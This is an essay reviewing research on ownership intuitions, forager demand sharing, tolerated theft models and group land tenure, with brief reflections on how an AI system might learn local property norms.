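People who know that a thing belongs to someone else do not always leave it alone. In *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019) studied what 152 children aged five to seven did when another child's things were within reach. The children came from four societies, in countries that included Germany, Kenya and Namibia. The researchers paired the children at an apparatus that held small resources, assigned each child one side, and coloured the resources so that both children could tell whose were whose.

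When the partner was present, most children took only their own things. When the partner was absent, some children in every society still left the partner's things alone, but the number who did varied considerably between societies.

The researchers had set up and marked who owned what, so the children who helped themselves were probably not confused about ownership. They may have thought the claim lapsed when the partner left, expected the partner not to mind, or simply seen a chance. An observer would record the same behaviour in each case. This is a problem for a robot that learns by watching, because norms will look more alike when people act in front of an owner than when they are alone. To judge whether it was acceptable for the cousin to take the motor, a robot would need to know how people in the village regard an absent owner's things.

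### From children's toys to adults' disagreements

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of children judging toys that a researcher brought along, and manufactured toys are rare in Vanuatu. In Kenya, girls chose the first holder more often than boys did. Both people in every video were women, so the researchers could not tell whether the actors' sex had affected this. Li and colleagues report that three-year-olds in Britain are more likely to give a ball to a boy than to a girl, even if the girl had it first. A child's answer can reflect who usually has such things as well as any rule about ownership.

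Adults, not children, settle most property disputes. A five-year-old on Motalava can say who should have a plastic ice cream cone, but adults decide who may use a boat or plant a garden. Few experiments compare adults across societies. The Japanese and British study does, and Xiao and colleagues have since compared Chinese adults' judgments with those of language models. Even within a single country, adults disagree more than one might expect.

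In *People Have Systematically Different Intuitions about Ownership even in Seemingly Simple Cases* (2022), Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger showed people simple events in which an object passes between two characters, varying the events step by step, and asked how much each character owned the object. Nearly everyone agreed about some events, but people had opposite intuitions about others. One group cared mainly about what the characters intended, and another cared mainly about who physically had the object.

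The full version of the work, *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* (2024), reports four experiments on American adults. The first, with 120 people, found the same mixture of agreement and conflict. In the second, another 120 people overestimated how far others would share their view and did not notice which cases were contentious. In the last two, with 130 participants each, a person's view of who owned an object predicted whether they thought it acceptable for someone to use, alter, control or destroy it. This held even when the questions never mentioned ownership.

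These disagreements were about more than wording. Two Americans can watch the same object change hands, reach opposite conclusions about who may throw it away, and each assume that everyone else agrees with them. In such cases, many people may believe they share a rule when they don't. A robot that asked one of them would get a confident answer and have no reason to ask anyone else.

Disagreement within a society also changes how one should read differences between societies. Take the story about the toy's maker, where 79% of five-year-olds in Vanuatu and 100% of those in the well-off Rio group chose the maker. If those shares held for all such children, two from Vanuatu picked at random would agree with probability

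0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67

whereas a child from Vanuatu and a child from Rio would agree with probability 0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × 0 = 0.79. The child from Vanuatu would agree more often with the stranger from Rio than with a neighbour. The samples are far too small to trust the exact figures, but the arithmetic holds whenever a majority in both places gives the same answer and one of the majorities is larger. Knowing which society a person comes from may then tell a model less than a couple of questions to that person would.

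### Where the intuitions come from

Psychologists disagree about what produces judgments about ownership. Some think people learn their society's property norms from those around them. Others think people have an intuitive theory of ownership, a largely unspoken set of ideas in which an invisible link connects an owner to a thing. On this view, people use the theory to work out who owns what and to predict, for example, that someone will be upset if a stranger takes their bicycle.

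Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, rejects both the social norms account and the intuitive theory account of ownership. In Boyer's view, the first is ad hoc, and the second assumes ideas about possession and ownership that themselves need explaining. Boyer proposes that ownership intuitions come from two systems working together. One handles competition over resources, and many other species have something like it. The other handles cooperation that benefits both sides, such as sharing, joint work and trade. Each responds to particular cues in the situation, and together they produce the sense that "this is hers" without any prior concept of ownership.

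Boyer applies the model well beyond toys, to squatters, the land rights of indigenous peoples, the abolition of slavery, and whether people own their seat on a bus or their place in a queue. This breadth is attractive, but it raises the question of which findings the model could not explain.

The Dani results fit this account. Children in Papua used control of permission and territory as cues to ownership much as Western children do, and such systems would be expected to track these cues. But someone with an intuitive theory of ownership would use them too, and a defender of the social norms account could argue that every society has reason to teach children to ask before they take things. All three accounts can explain the agreement across cultures, so it doesn't show which one is right.

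The Kikuyu results do more to narrow the possible explanations. Some researchers had suggested that the first possession rule is an innate bias, perhaps one that humans share with other animals. But an innate bias should not appear at age two or three in one place and only at eight or nine in another, as this rule does. Kanngiesser and colleagues take this as evidence that a child's surroundings shape the rule. The age difference is stronger evidence against a fixed inborn rule than against Boyer's theory, in which two systems could produce different judgments where children meet different kinds of competition and cooperation. Norm learning explains the delay at least as simply as Boyer's theory does, and it also readily explains why respect for an absent partner's things varied so much.

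*Why Children Believe They Are Owned* (Starmans and Friedman, 2023) presents evidence against norm learning. Starmans and Friedman asked American children aged four to seven whether anyone owns various people and animals. The children said that somebody owned a pictured child 69% of the time, compared with 35% for adults. In a second experiment, children said that parents own their children in 86% of their answers, but that teachers own their pupils in 28%. They were less likely to see a child as owned if the child made decisions against a parent's wishes.

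Hardly anyone tells American children that their parents own them. Starmans and Friedman think the children inferred it from a principle they already had, that something can be owned if it does not make its own decisions. The same principle would explain why they said that pets have owners and giraffes mostly don't. The children said that a child owns its parent only 34% of the time, which suggests that they did not take "own" to mean "be related to", as in "my son", since relatedness runs both ways.

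This favours the intuitive theory account, because the children seem to have applied a general idea to a case nobody had taught them. *Data ownership judgments in childhood*, by Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori, examines another case that older customs do not cover, the data that apps hold about people. Still, the finding about parents comes from one country, and children in a Kikuyu or Dani village might not say the same.

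American adults disagree sharply over a simple handover, which is hard to explain if people absorb their society's norms, since these adults grew up under the same ones. It is also unclear why the same cues would produce opposite intuitions if evolution gave everybody the same two systems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that at least two intuitive theories are in circulation, which describes the pattern well but doesn't explain why one person holds the first theory and their neighbour the second.

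On balance, the evidence counts against the simplest versions of both accounts, that children are born with a rule about first possession or that they just repeat what adults tell them. It does not yet decide between Boyer's two systems and an intuitive theory that experience adjusts. The answer would affect how someone builds a learned property model. If people everywhere decide ownership mostly from a few cues, the model could start with creation, permission and territory, and learn from local people how to weigh them. That starting point would be less useful, and could cause errors, if people rely mostly on norms.

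The cross-cultural experiments may also make societies look more alike than they are, because participants in nearly all of them judged who owns a thing or who should get it. People in two societies can agree on that and still disagree about what an owner may refuse, as in the two imaginary villages.

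## Demand sharing and tolerated theft among foragers

In some hunter-gatherer societies, an owner can refuse very little. When a hunter brings a large animal back to camp, most of the meat goes to other people, even though everyone knows who killed it. Anthropologists disagree about why hunters put up with this. The disagreement matters for an AI system that learns property norms, because a hunter who has no right to refuse can look the same to an observer as one who gives way to avoid a quarrel.

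Most of the numbers come from the Hadza in the wooded savannah of northern Tanzania, the Ache in the forests of eastern Paraguay, and the !Kung, or Ju/'hoansi, in Botswana and Namibia. Researchers collected many of these numbers between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Ache were already spending part of their time in farming settlements.

### How people ask, and how they avoid giving

In *A genealogy of 'demand sharing'*, Altman credits the anthropologist Nicolas Peterson with introducing the term "demand sharing" in 1993. Peterson argued that much of the giving among foragers begins with the person who wants something rather than with the generosity of the person who has it.

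A demand for a share can be phrased as a statement of need. Lavi and Friesem (2019), in *Towards a Broader View of Hunter-Gatherer Sharing*, describe a video of a two-year-old Aboriginal boy asking his aunt for some of the fish she is grilling. She tells him to say that he has no fish rather than that he wants some. He rephrases, and she gives him a piece at once. Lavi interprets this as the boy learning to claim his share while respecting his aunt's autonomy.

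Other demands are blunter, and after the first gift they turn to whoever now has the food. *Evading Sharing Rules* quotes an account in which a child cries out for food and someone nearby hands it over. Others then ask the child for some, often taking it from the child's hand while explaining that they are a big sister or big brother.

People who openly refuse to share face social consequences. Among the Nayaka of southern India, people expect to get what they ask for and feel obliged to give, and they don't keep track of debts. Only criticism enforces this obligation. Observers have also heard people in other foraging groups mock the stingy, but this evidence is mostly anecdotal.

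People who want to keep something usually hide it or lie about having it. *Evading Sharing Rules* describes this as a widespread and deliberate strategy. Some Haiǁom in southern Africa divide their tobacco between two pouches, one to share and one to hide. People also hide what they have when they want to receive more, since a person with no visible tobacco has a better claim to someone else's.

This hiding suggests that foragers care about keeping things, and that the obligation to share mostly covers what other people can see. An owner who can't decently refuse a request may still control who knows what he has. People can also avoid requests by never having a surplus. If anything beyond a family's immediate needs will go to the neighbours, the family has less reason to spend another afternoon getting it.

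### Owning meat that other people will eat

How strongly a request obliges someone to share depends on what is requested. Hawkes (1993), in *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work*, cites Lorna Marshall's report that the !Kung shared small animals and plant foods with their immediate family or with whomever they chose, while everyone shared the large animals. A man could apparently keep a spring hare for his own family but not an antelope. Among the Ache, the sharing pattern depends on the kind of food and is the same whether a man or a woman brought it in. A model based only on who acquired the food would therefore miss most of the rule.

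Gurven and Jaeggi (2015) note in *Food Sharing* that someone other than the hunter may hand out the meat. In many accounts, certain people have a recognised claim to a portion because they helped with the hunt or lent an arrow or a canoe. These claims form a structured set of rights, even though it does not include a right to keep the meat.

On the bundle account of ownership, a hunter can own meat that he must share. He may have the credit for the kill, a particular cut, or a say in who gets what, but he has no right to keep his neighbours away from the meat. In Hohfeld's terms, a neighbour has a power, because asking for meat places the hunter under a duty to give it. On Merrill's exclusion account, the meat would not be the hunter's property, and some researchers conclude that game in these societies has no individual owner. Much of this disagreement is about the word "owner", since both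 sides could accept the same description of who may do what.

### Deriving tolerated theft

In the 1980s the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed an explanation of food sharing that doesn't assume a duty to share. Winterhalder (1997), in *Gifts given, gifts taken*, sets out the reasoning. Some of the food foragers get comes in units too large for one person to eat at once. The more someone already has, the less the next portion is worth to them. A hungry companion therefore values that portion more than a well-fed holder does, and has more reason to fight for it. Both would rather avoid a fight, so the holder lets portions go as long as the other person wants them more.

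Let V(q) be the value of holding q units, where V rises with q but ever more slowly. The holder starts with P units and the taker with none. After x units have passed, the next one passes if

V(x + 1) − V(x) > V(P − x) − V(P − x − 1)

The left side is what the taker would gain from the unit, and the right side is what the holder would lose. The model assumes that the taker and holder are equally strong, so the unit goes to whoever values it more.

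Suppose the value of food to a person is the square root of the amount held, and the holder has 16 units while the taker has none. When one unit changes hands, the value to the taker rises from √0 to √1, a gain of 1, and the value to the holder falls from √16 to √15, a loss of about 0.13.

| Unit | What the taker would gain | What the holder would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 0.127 |
| 4th | 0.268 | 0.141 |
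| 8th | 0.183 | 0.172 |
| 9th | 0.172 | 0.183 |

The eighth unit still matters slightly more to the taker, so the holder lets it go. The ninth matters more to the holder, who would resist losing it, so the transfers stop at 8 units each. The holder's value has fallen from 4 to 2.83, while the taker's has risen from 0 to 2.83. Their combined value has risen from 4 to 5.66, although neither was trying to raise it.

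Any curve that keeps flattening, not just the square root, gives an equal split if both people have the same curve and neither has any other food. Usually one of them does have other food, and then they divide the packet unequally and end up with equal totals. If the taker already has 4 units of nuts, both finish with 10, so the taker gets only 6 of the packet's 16 units. If the holder has the 4 extra units instead, the taker gets 10.

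The holder loses more when there are more takers. With 15 hungry companions, everyone ends up with 1 unit, so the holder's value drops from 4 to 1, each companion gains 1, and the total value rises from 4 to 16. Winterhalder also concludes from this pattern that apparent generosity might be self-interested. If people feel indebted in proportion to how much a gift was worth to them, a giver earns the most gratitude by handing small portions to as many needy people as possible.

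Tolerated theft also depends on the size of the food packet, and *A marginal model of tolerated theft* concludes that packets of intermediate size are the most likely to be subject to it. Two people with a giraffe can both eat until they are full, so the holder loses nothing when the other person takes some, and this does not count as tolerated theft.

Tolerated theft is a model of possession, not ownership. The result depends on how much food each person holds and how hungry they are, so it would be the same if the holder had killed the animal, found it dead or stolen it. The model could therefore explain why meat moves around a camp whether or not people there think the hunter is entitled to keep it.

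### Testing it on the Ache

Winterhalder regards a study of the Ache by Kaplan and Hill as the clearest field test. As the model predicts, the Ache distributed food more widely when it came in large packets and when different people found it at different times. But they often saved food for people who were absent when the others divided it. The men who seemed best able to defend a large share did not get one, and hunters received less than other people. Kaplan and Hill thought that this last result ruled out the model.

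This evidence can be weaker than it looks, because a hunter who has already eaten should receive less of the packet. In the example above, a holder with 4 extra units keeps only 6 of the 16. The result about strength is harder to explain away. If the holder were strong enough that his losses counted double in any dispute, he would keep 13 units and the taker would get only 3. If differences in strength had no visible effect on how the Ache divided meat, something other than the threat of a fight probably determined the shares.

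The tolerated theft model also has trouble explaining why people save food for someone who is absent, since that person isn't there to take it. A defender could reply that the absent person would come back hungry and complain, but this explanation depends on what people think that person is owed, which is close to admitting a norm. Winterhalder defends the model by arguing that Blurton Jones meant to explain how food sharing began, and that established systems may work differently.

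The model can also explain why some people do not produce a surplus. In Blurton Jones's simulations, some hunters did better by giving up hunting and scrounging from the others, which lowered the group's average harvest. The number of scroungers is limited because they do well only while there are enough hunters to support them. Full-time scrounging was unlikely in small groups and became more likely as groups grew. Good hunters had little reason to leave, because the scroungers could follow them.

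### Insurance and repayment

A hunter who gives meat away today might be gaining a claim on someone else's meat tomorrow. Gurven and Jaeggi calculate the benefit for six foragers who each fail on 60% of days. If their luck is independent and they pool what they catch, the chance that all six come home with nothing is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%.

Pooling works less well for Hadza big game. Hawkes puts a Hadza hunter's chance of killing or scavenging a large animal at about 3% a day, and an average camp has about eight men. On these figures, the chance that none of them succeeds on a given day is

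0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78

Sharing still helps, since the camp gets a large animal about every four days, while a man on his own would wait a month. A carcass can also last more than one meal. But a family that wanted reliable food every day would do better hunting small game or gathering plants, which fails much less often.

The insurance argument also requires that people who give food get food back. *Hadza meat sharing* (2001) tested predictions from a simple version of this argument against data on who received Hadza meat, and found that they did not match. McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, report that in several studies the successful foragers gave away more over time than they got back. James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza, had already questioned whether such sharing is a form of exchange. A hunter who has little say over who gets his meat can hardly use it to put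 chosen partners in his debt.

Gurven and Jaeggi do not think unequal returns disprove the theory. Insurance policyholders who never make a claim also pay in more than they get out, and a good hunter might benefit only when he is ill or injured. That is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because a study lasting a few months could easily miss that benefit.

The evidence that sharing works as insurance is better over longer periods. The Ju/'hoansi have a system of gift exchange called hxaro, which links people in different territories. According to McCall and Widerquist, Polly Wiessner's work showed that these partnerships gave people somewhere to go when food or water ran short at home. Hxaro differs from dividing an antelope because people choose their partners and keep up the relationship over years.

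Repayment also seems to depend on whether people stay together. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2016) reports more reciprocal sharing among the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, in camps whose membership changed less. This makes sense, as there is little point in keeping track of favours with someone who may be gone next week. An observer could therefore find reciprocity in one Agta camp and very little of it in another.

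### Why hunt at all?

If most of the meat goes to other people, hunting looks like a poor way to feed a family. Hawkes compared how much food a man's own household could expect to eat if he hunted with how much it could expect if he gathered.

| People | Hunting, after others take their shares | Gathering, after others take their shares |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung | About 2,560 Cal a day from large game | 12,000 Cal a day, or 4,000 to 6,000 allowing for processing |
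| Ache | 174 Cal an hour, including honey | 580 to 1,330 Cal an hour |
| Hadza | About 900 Cal a day from large game | About 3,900 (tubers) or 10,000 (berries) Cal a day |

One !Kung hunter brought in 28,200 calories a day but had to divide them among 11 families. Six other men who caught only small animals averaged 2,719 calories a day, so they could feed their own households slightly better than he could.

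Hawkes concludes that the meat of large animals is a public good, which people can consume without having helped to provide it. Economists expect self-interested people to supply too little of such goods unless they get some separate reward. Hawkes suggests that the reward is attention. People listen to good hunters and want them as neighbours, which gives the hunters more potential allies and mates. Later versions of this idea treat hunting and sharing as costly signals, which are hard to fake because only a capable person can manage them.

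The comparison has weak points. The !Kung figure comes from four weeks in 1964 and four warthogs, all killed by one man with excellent dogs. For the Ache and Hadza, Hawkes used what women gathered to estimate what men could gather. Comparing calories also ignores the different nutrients in meat, which would give a family some reason to want a hunter even if he brought home less energy. Still, the gap in all three societies is wide enough that feeding the household seems unlikely to be the only reason men hunt big game.

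Signalling and tolerated theft can be compatible because they explain different things. The attention a man gets could explain why he hunts giraffe, but not why he can't keep the meat. Hawkes explains that by the difficulty of excluding other people, which is the core of Blurton Jones's model. Gurven and Jaeggi conclude from statistical studies that no single explanation covers all food sharing. A man might give to his brother out of family feeling, to a reliable partner in the hope that he will share in return, and to everyone else because it is hard to stop them from taking some.

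### Moving away from people who don't hunt

Demand sharing seems open to abuse, since people who never hunt can still ask for meat. An agent-based model, a simulation of many families following simple rules, suggests that frequent movement could limit this abuse. Each simulated family hunts, uses up energy, and can store at most 30 days' worth as body fat. It can move between 20 locations when it takes in too little energy. In the sharing populations, families must divide whatever they catch with everyone else in camp.

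In simulations of moderately harsh conditions, where hunts succeeded on about a third of days, populations that shared usually lasted the full 1,500 years, while those that did not soon died out. The designers then let families appear that rarely hunted but still took their shares. When nobody could move, these free riders multiplied until the population collapsed, even if game was always present. When families could move, free riders stayed at about 10% and the population survived without anyone punishing the free riders.

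In the model, sharing populations with free riders survived when families moved about every 5 to 30 days. Most of the 12 real foraging groups its designers looked at move roughly that often. The !Kung are the clear exception, moving about every 63 days, perhaps because they depend on wells.

The fit is encouraging, but the model assumes the norm. Its sharing families cannot refuse or hide anything, so it shows how demand sharing might survive free riders but doesn't explain why any particular hunter complies. It also assumes more successful hunting than Hawkes found. The designers cite a success rate of 28% for the Hadza, compared with Hawkes's 3%, presumably because Hawkes counted only large animals. People share large animals most widely, so the lower figure may be more relevant. The model's prediction that settled sharers will collapse must also be incomplete, because people in permanent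 settlements still face demands from relatives, including for cash and the use of vehicles.

### What Hadza people choose in private

Hadza behavior in experiments is evidence against the idea that foragers share because they prefer equal outcomes. People with that preference should share in private too. *What explains Hadza food sharing?* reports results from two games. In the Dictator Game, one person decides how to divide a sum with another, and in the Ultimatum Game, the other person can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Hadza players were less willing to share than people in complex societies, despite how much they share in daily life, and were less willing in small camps than in large ones.

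Those games let players give but not take, whereas people in a Hadza camp do both. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, allowed both. They had 117 Hadza adults, one at a time and away from the main camp, divide food with an anonymous campmate, whose photograph lay face down. Dolan (2026), in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, reports that the food was represented by 12 tokens, which stood for dried banana chips. A coin flip decided whether the participant began with eight tokens and the campmate with four, or the other way round, and the participant could then move tokens in either direction.

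Of those who started with more, 40.9% gave some away and 30% took even more. Of those who started with less, nearly 59% took tokens, and many took enough to end up with more than their campmate. The most common choice overall was to leave the campmate with nothing. Participants with more experience of outside cultures were somewhat more willing to accept having less than their campmate.

Smith and colleagues conclude that food sharing in a camp need not depend on private preferences for fairness. People who want a share may have to press for it, or follow a norm that others enforce. The experiment is convincing about preferences, but it gives less direct support to demand sharing as the alternative, because nobody in the game made a request. Secretly taking tokens from an anonymous person is closer to theft than to asking a hunter for meat in front of the whole camp. Such choices, like those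 of the children in Kanngiesser and colleagues' study who took an absent partner's things, may reveal more about what people want than about what their norms allow.

### Was there ever "primitive communism"?

In the nineteenth century, Lewis Henry Morgan treated equality as a defining feature of an early stage of society, and Friedrich Engels built on his work to argue that the first humans held property in common. Critics call this primitive communism a myth, and they have a strong case against the idea that all foragers live alike.

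McCall and Widerquist point out that many foraging societies have considerable inequality, and that some developed it before farming began. Some egalitarian foraging societies simply lack large differences in wealth and power, while others also have strict sharing norms and forcefully uphold them. Researchers once treated the Ju/'hoansi as typical foragers, but McCall and Widerquist consider them an extreme example of the second kind. They think that strong egalitarianism developed to cope with the risk of running out of food.

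There are many other exceptions. The Mikea of south-west Madagascar, who are foragers, rarely share food. The Ache share the same animals differently on forest treks than in their permanent settlement, where there are many more people. Even the groups that do share widely are poor evidence about the distant past. Kalahari foragers, for example, have long had dealings with neighbouring farmers.

A further objection is that "egalitarian" societies are often unequal in seven areas of life, including leadership, relations between men and women, and material wealth and land (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025, *Egalitarianism is not Equality*). Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden propose calling a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own resources, status and autonomy. Demand sharing is one way people do this.

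In an interview with Dolan, Stibbard-Hawkes rejects the claim, made in some coverage of the Hadza experiment, that forager equality isn't real. He says Hadza food sharing produces more equal results than those in many market societies, but people often have to get their share by pressuring others, with a good deal of complaining.

This reply seems right, and it also counts against calling the arrangement "communism". If the meat and tobacco in a camp belonged to everybody, people would have little reason to hide them or to teach a child the polite way to ask. Requests alone don't prove that the holder is the owner, since people sometimes ask the keeper of a common store for their portion. But requests and hiding together look more like individual ownership with a weak right to refuse. A group may still hold land in common while its members own their tools.

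### Respecting an owner who has to give

An obligation to give when asked is different from permission to take, and a property model needs to represent them separately. A request lets the owner offer a smaller share or say that there is none left, and it lets him be seen to give. Someone who takes without asking removes those options, even if the owner would have said yes. The evidence from foragers therefore suggests that the first section was too quick to say that the cousin who took the outboard motor merely skipped a formality if its owner could not decently have refused.

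Suppose a household robot is looking after a family's food and tobacco in a place where people are obliged to give when asked, and a neighbour asks for some tobacco. If the robot refuses because the tobacco isn't the neighbour's, it protects the family's property but makes the family look stingy. If it hands over everything in the house, it gives away more than the family would. The sensible course is usually to pass the request to the owner or to give what the owner has set aside for visitors.

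Then the neighbour asks whether there is any more. A robot that answers truthfully may reveal the second pouch, when hiding it was the owner's main way of saying no. The robot can avoid this without lying if it follows a general rule against telling visitors what the family has, whether the cupboard is full or empty. If it keeps quiet only when there is something to hide, the neighbours will soon work out that its silence means there is more.

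A language model can make the same mistake in conversation. If someone asks whether they may refuse a cousin's request for food, the model could answer that they own the food and may do as they like with it. Where people are obliged to grant such requests, a better answer would depend on what kind of food it is, how much the person has, who else knows about it, and what people will say if they keep it.

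## Land and goods that belong to groups

Foragers own tobacco and tools individually, but few own land that way. Lee reports in *Power and Property in Twenty-First Century Foragers* that a group of kin usually holds the land, and that this arrangement was until recently more widespread than private landownership. Knowing that a group owns land isn't enough to know what each member may do with it, because a member can have the right to use it, to admit outsiders, or to transfer it by sale, gift or inheritance without having the other two rights.

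### Acorns, deer and other people's trees

The people of Elem, a Clear Lake Pomo village in California, held several kinds of property rights. Freeman and Anderies (2015), in *A Comparative Ethnoarchaeological Analysis of Corporate Territorial Ownership*, explain that any villager could gather acorns on the village's island. On the mainland, families held nearly 90 named tracts, but each family had a right only to the oak trees on its tract. Outside the acorn harvest, anyone from Elem could cross the tract to hunt, and the hunter had the right to the game. People from other villages could not cross the tract or hunt on it.

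The families depended on the village's power to keep outsiders away. Freeman and Anderies argue that without that power, people from competing villages could have entered a family's oak grove without fear of reprisal.

Clear Lake Pomo men normally passed their land to their sons. Among the Nomlaki, also in California, a man could own particular trees, but nobody inherited them. Among Tiv farmers in Nigeria, a household gains a right to enough land by living in a compound. According to *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* (2016), households keep moving until they find a compound head they like.

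Communal property, which a group can keep others from using even if it seldom does, differs from open access, where nobody has the right to exclude anyone. For example, Shoshone people in eastern California told the anthropologist Julian Steward that no family, village or band owned the land where they gathered seeds, and that anyone could use it. The seeds still belonged to whoever harvested them.

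### Permission that hosts rarely refuse

Communal property can look like open access when the owners are hospitable. Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality among Human Foragers*, compared four groups of Kalahari Bushmen, also called San: the Nharo, !Kung, G/wi and !Ko. In all four, people inherit rights to a territory through either parent. Nobody marks the borders, but people recognise them by landmarks such as groves of trees. Outsiders always ask before using a territory's resources, and their hosts rarely if ever refuse.

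Visitors ask an "owner", typically an elder of long standing, who has no special claim to the food or water. The band decides by consensus, and the owner announces the decision.

Asking for permission can matter even if the answer is always yes, because the permission doesn't have to be permanent. George Silberbauer, who studied the G/wi, reported that bands gave unwelcome visitors permission to stay and later eased them out. People also avoid asking where they have no standing. In a comment published with Cashdan's article, Polly Wiessner described 86 visits that 20 !Kung made over two years. In 80 of them, the visitor went to a band where they already had suitable exchange ties. Wiessner thought the !Kung would no more ask to use land without such ties than other people would ask to use a stranger's house for a few weeks.

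So the low refusal rate covers only requests that people thought were proper to make. A model that learned property norms from the answers would have few examples of refusal and might treat the land as open to all. That would be wrong even for the easygoing !Kung, who may be hostile to someone who moves in without asking and has no relatives there.

Visitors also gain from asking, because their hosts know where the food is. One resident of the central Kalahari told Cashdan that owners never refuse newcomers but may tell them which side of the territory to use. Trespassing is also hard to hide, because people who walk a long way for melons or roots have to stay a while to make the trip worthwhile, and the residents will probably notice them.

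### When land repays its defence

In *Human Territoriality* (1978), Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith used the economic defensibility model from biology to explain why some groups guard their land more closely than others. The model predicts that people will defend a territory when the extra food they get from keeping others out outweighs the effort and risk of patrolling and fighting.

Dense food lowers that cost because people need less land. If a band needs *F* units of food and each square kilometre supplies *d* units, it needs an area of *F/d*. The border of a round territory of that size has length

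L = 2√(πF/d)

Land with four times as much food per square kilometre needs a border only half as long to enclose the same amount of food. Predictability also matters, because guarding a place wastes effort if the food doesn't appear. The model also requires rivals, since people gain little by excluding others when there is plenty for everyone.

The Vedda of Sri Lanka fit the model well. Their territories were only two or three hours' walk across. They marked borders by carving a figure of a man with a drawn bow into tree trunks, and they might shoot intruders.

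The Bushman groups do not fit so easily. Cashdan used rainfall as a stand-in for food, because plant growth in deserts closely follows rain.

| Group | Yearly rain at the study site | Year-to-year variation in the region | Size of a territory | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nharo | About 400 mm | 30–40% | Sometimes about 30 km², often much larger in the south | Known for hospitality |
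| !Kung | About 400 mm | 25–30% | 300–600 km² | Widespread visiting |
| G/wi | About 345 mm | 45–65% | 457–1,036 km² | Alliances across the region |
| !Ko | About 325 mm | 50–70% | Unknown | Known for hostility to strangers |

The !Ko exclude outsiders the most of the four groups, although the model predicts that they would be the least territorial because their food is the scarcest and least predictable. Cashdan explains this by distinguishing two ways to defend land. People can guard its perimeter, as the Vedda did, or control who joins the group that uses it, which Cashdan calls social boundary defence. The second method takes about the same effort however large the territory is. If all four groups need similar effort to exclude outsiders, the group with the least food should do it most, because it has the most to gain.

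Bushmen often cope with a local shortage by moving in with relatives, so hunger might still make them want more friends elsewhere. Cashdan replies that moving in works only if some neighbours have food to spare, and they may not when a whole region is short. Hideaki Terashima, another commentator, found too little evidence that the !Ko faced regional shortages while the other groups faced only local ones.

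Cashdan's figures also pose a problem for the theory that perimeter defence suits small territories. The peoples who practise it have territories of roughly 300 square miles (777 km²) or less, but !Kung territories are also below that limit, and the G/wi average of 780 km² is almost exactly on it. Size alone therefore cannot explain why the !Kung and G/wi control membership instead of guarding borders.

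Smith, who had helped introduce the model, objected to counting social boundary defence as territorial behaviour, because perimeter defence benefits only the residents, whereas visitors and hosts both gain from sharing information and being able to visit each other later. Some of the evidence is also disputed. Silberbauer described G/wi bands with defined territories, but another ethnographer, Jiro Tanaka, reported that they had neither territories nor fixed membership. With only four groups in the comparison, reclassifying one makes a considerable difference.

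### Tests on more societies

Freeman and Anderies tested the model on 339 forager societies against a rival explanation based on shared use. In that explanation, when food becomes scarcer, each forager searches for longer, and together they deplete the land further. A drought can then push the land into a state where people must search constantly to stay alive. Ownership rules reduce this danger by limiting who harvests where, and they make it easier to know where other people will be.

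Both explanations predict more group ownership where there is more fishing or warfare, and the data fit this. But economic defensibility predicts more ownership where food is dense and reliable, while the rival explanation predicts more where food is sparse and unreliable. The results supported the rival explanation, since at a given population density, societies were more likely to own territory where rainfall varied more and where plants grew more slowly.

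The evidence is stronger for rainfall than for plant growth. On a scale where 1 means a variable almost certainly belongs in the best statistical model, the rainfall term scored 1 and the plant-growth term 0.58. Having neighbours or linguistic relatives who owned territory also scored 1, so groups may have partly copied or inherited their rules.

The analysis has a weakness. Because population density, rainfall variation and plant growth were hard to separate statistically, the final equation includes them only as products:

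log-odds of ownership = … + a(D × V) + b(D × P), with a > 0 and b < 0

*D* is population density, *V* is variation in rainfall and *P* is plant growth. After accounting for the rainfall term, Freeman and Anderies were puzzled to find that denser populations appeared less likely to own territory. But when *b* is negative, raising either *D* or *P* always lowers the second term, so the form of the equation may have produced this result.

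Herding societies also give the defensibility model little support. MLab's *Paper in Current Anthropology* (2019), from an anthropology research group at Ohio State University, compares 30 of them in Africa. Open and common property occurred in similar environments, and common property was more likely where the herders were surrounded by other groups. The research group next studied 30 forager societies, and resource density, predictability and competition did not explain the differences among them either.

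Studies of our closest relatives also give reason to doubt that the ability to defend a range explains territoriality. In *Ranging and territoriality in African Apes*, Surbeck, Supple and colleagues (2026) estimated how easily apes could defend their ranges by comparing how far they travel in a day with the width of the range. Chimpanzees and bonobos did not differ significantly on this measure, yet only chimpanzees are intensely and often lethally territorial.

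*To Guard or Not to Guard?* reports that foragers who live in larger areas, at lower densities and with more movement are less likely to behave territorially. The model predicts this, but such people may also find it harder to organise a defence. Codding, Parker and Jones (2019), in *Territorial behavior among Western North American foragers*, point out that defending territory requires cooperation within the group.

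Part of the problem may be that these studies give each society a single label. MLab's *Paper in Human Ecology* (2020) concludes that foragers combine several property regimes because they use several kinds of resource. At Elem, oak groves and hunting grounds were on the same land but had different rules. Economic defensibility could still explain why people guard a particular grove, even if it doesn't predict which societies own territory. For an AI system that learns property norms, facts about the local climate are therefore a poor substitute for asking people about each resource.

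### A title that a court recognised

A state's courts may also recognise ownership that began in a group's own customs. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, the High Court of Australia held in 1992 that the Meriam people's rights to the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait, had survived after Queensland annexed them in 1879. The court declared that the Meriam people were entitled, against the whole world, to possess, occupy, use and enjoy most of the islands' land.

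The court recognised the Meriam people's title as a group and left their own laws and customs to determine who among them held what. This mattered because the trial judge had found that the islanders regarded all the land as belonging to individuals or smaller groups, not to the community as a whole. The Meriam people could exclude nearly everyone from the land, but they could not sell their title to outsiders. They could surrender it to the Crown, and the government had the power to extinguish it. Australia's Native Title Act of 1993 covers communal, group and individual rights that come from traditional law and custom.

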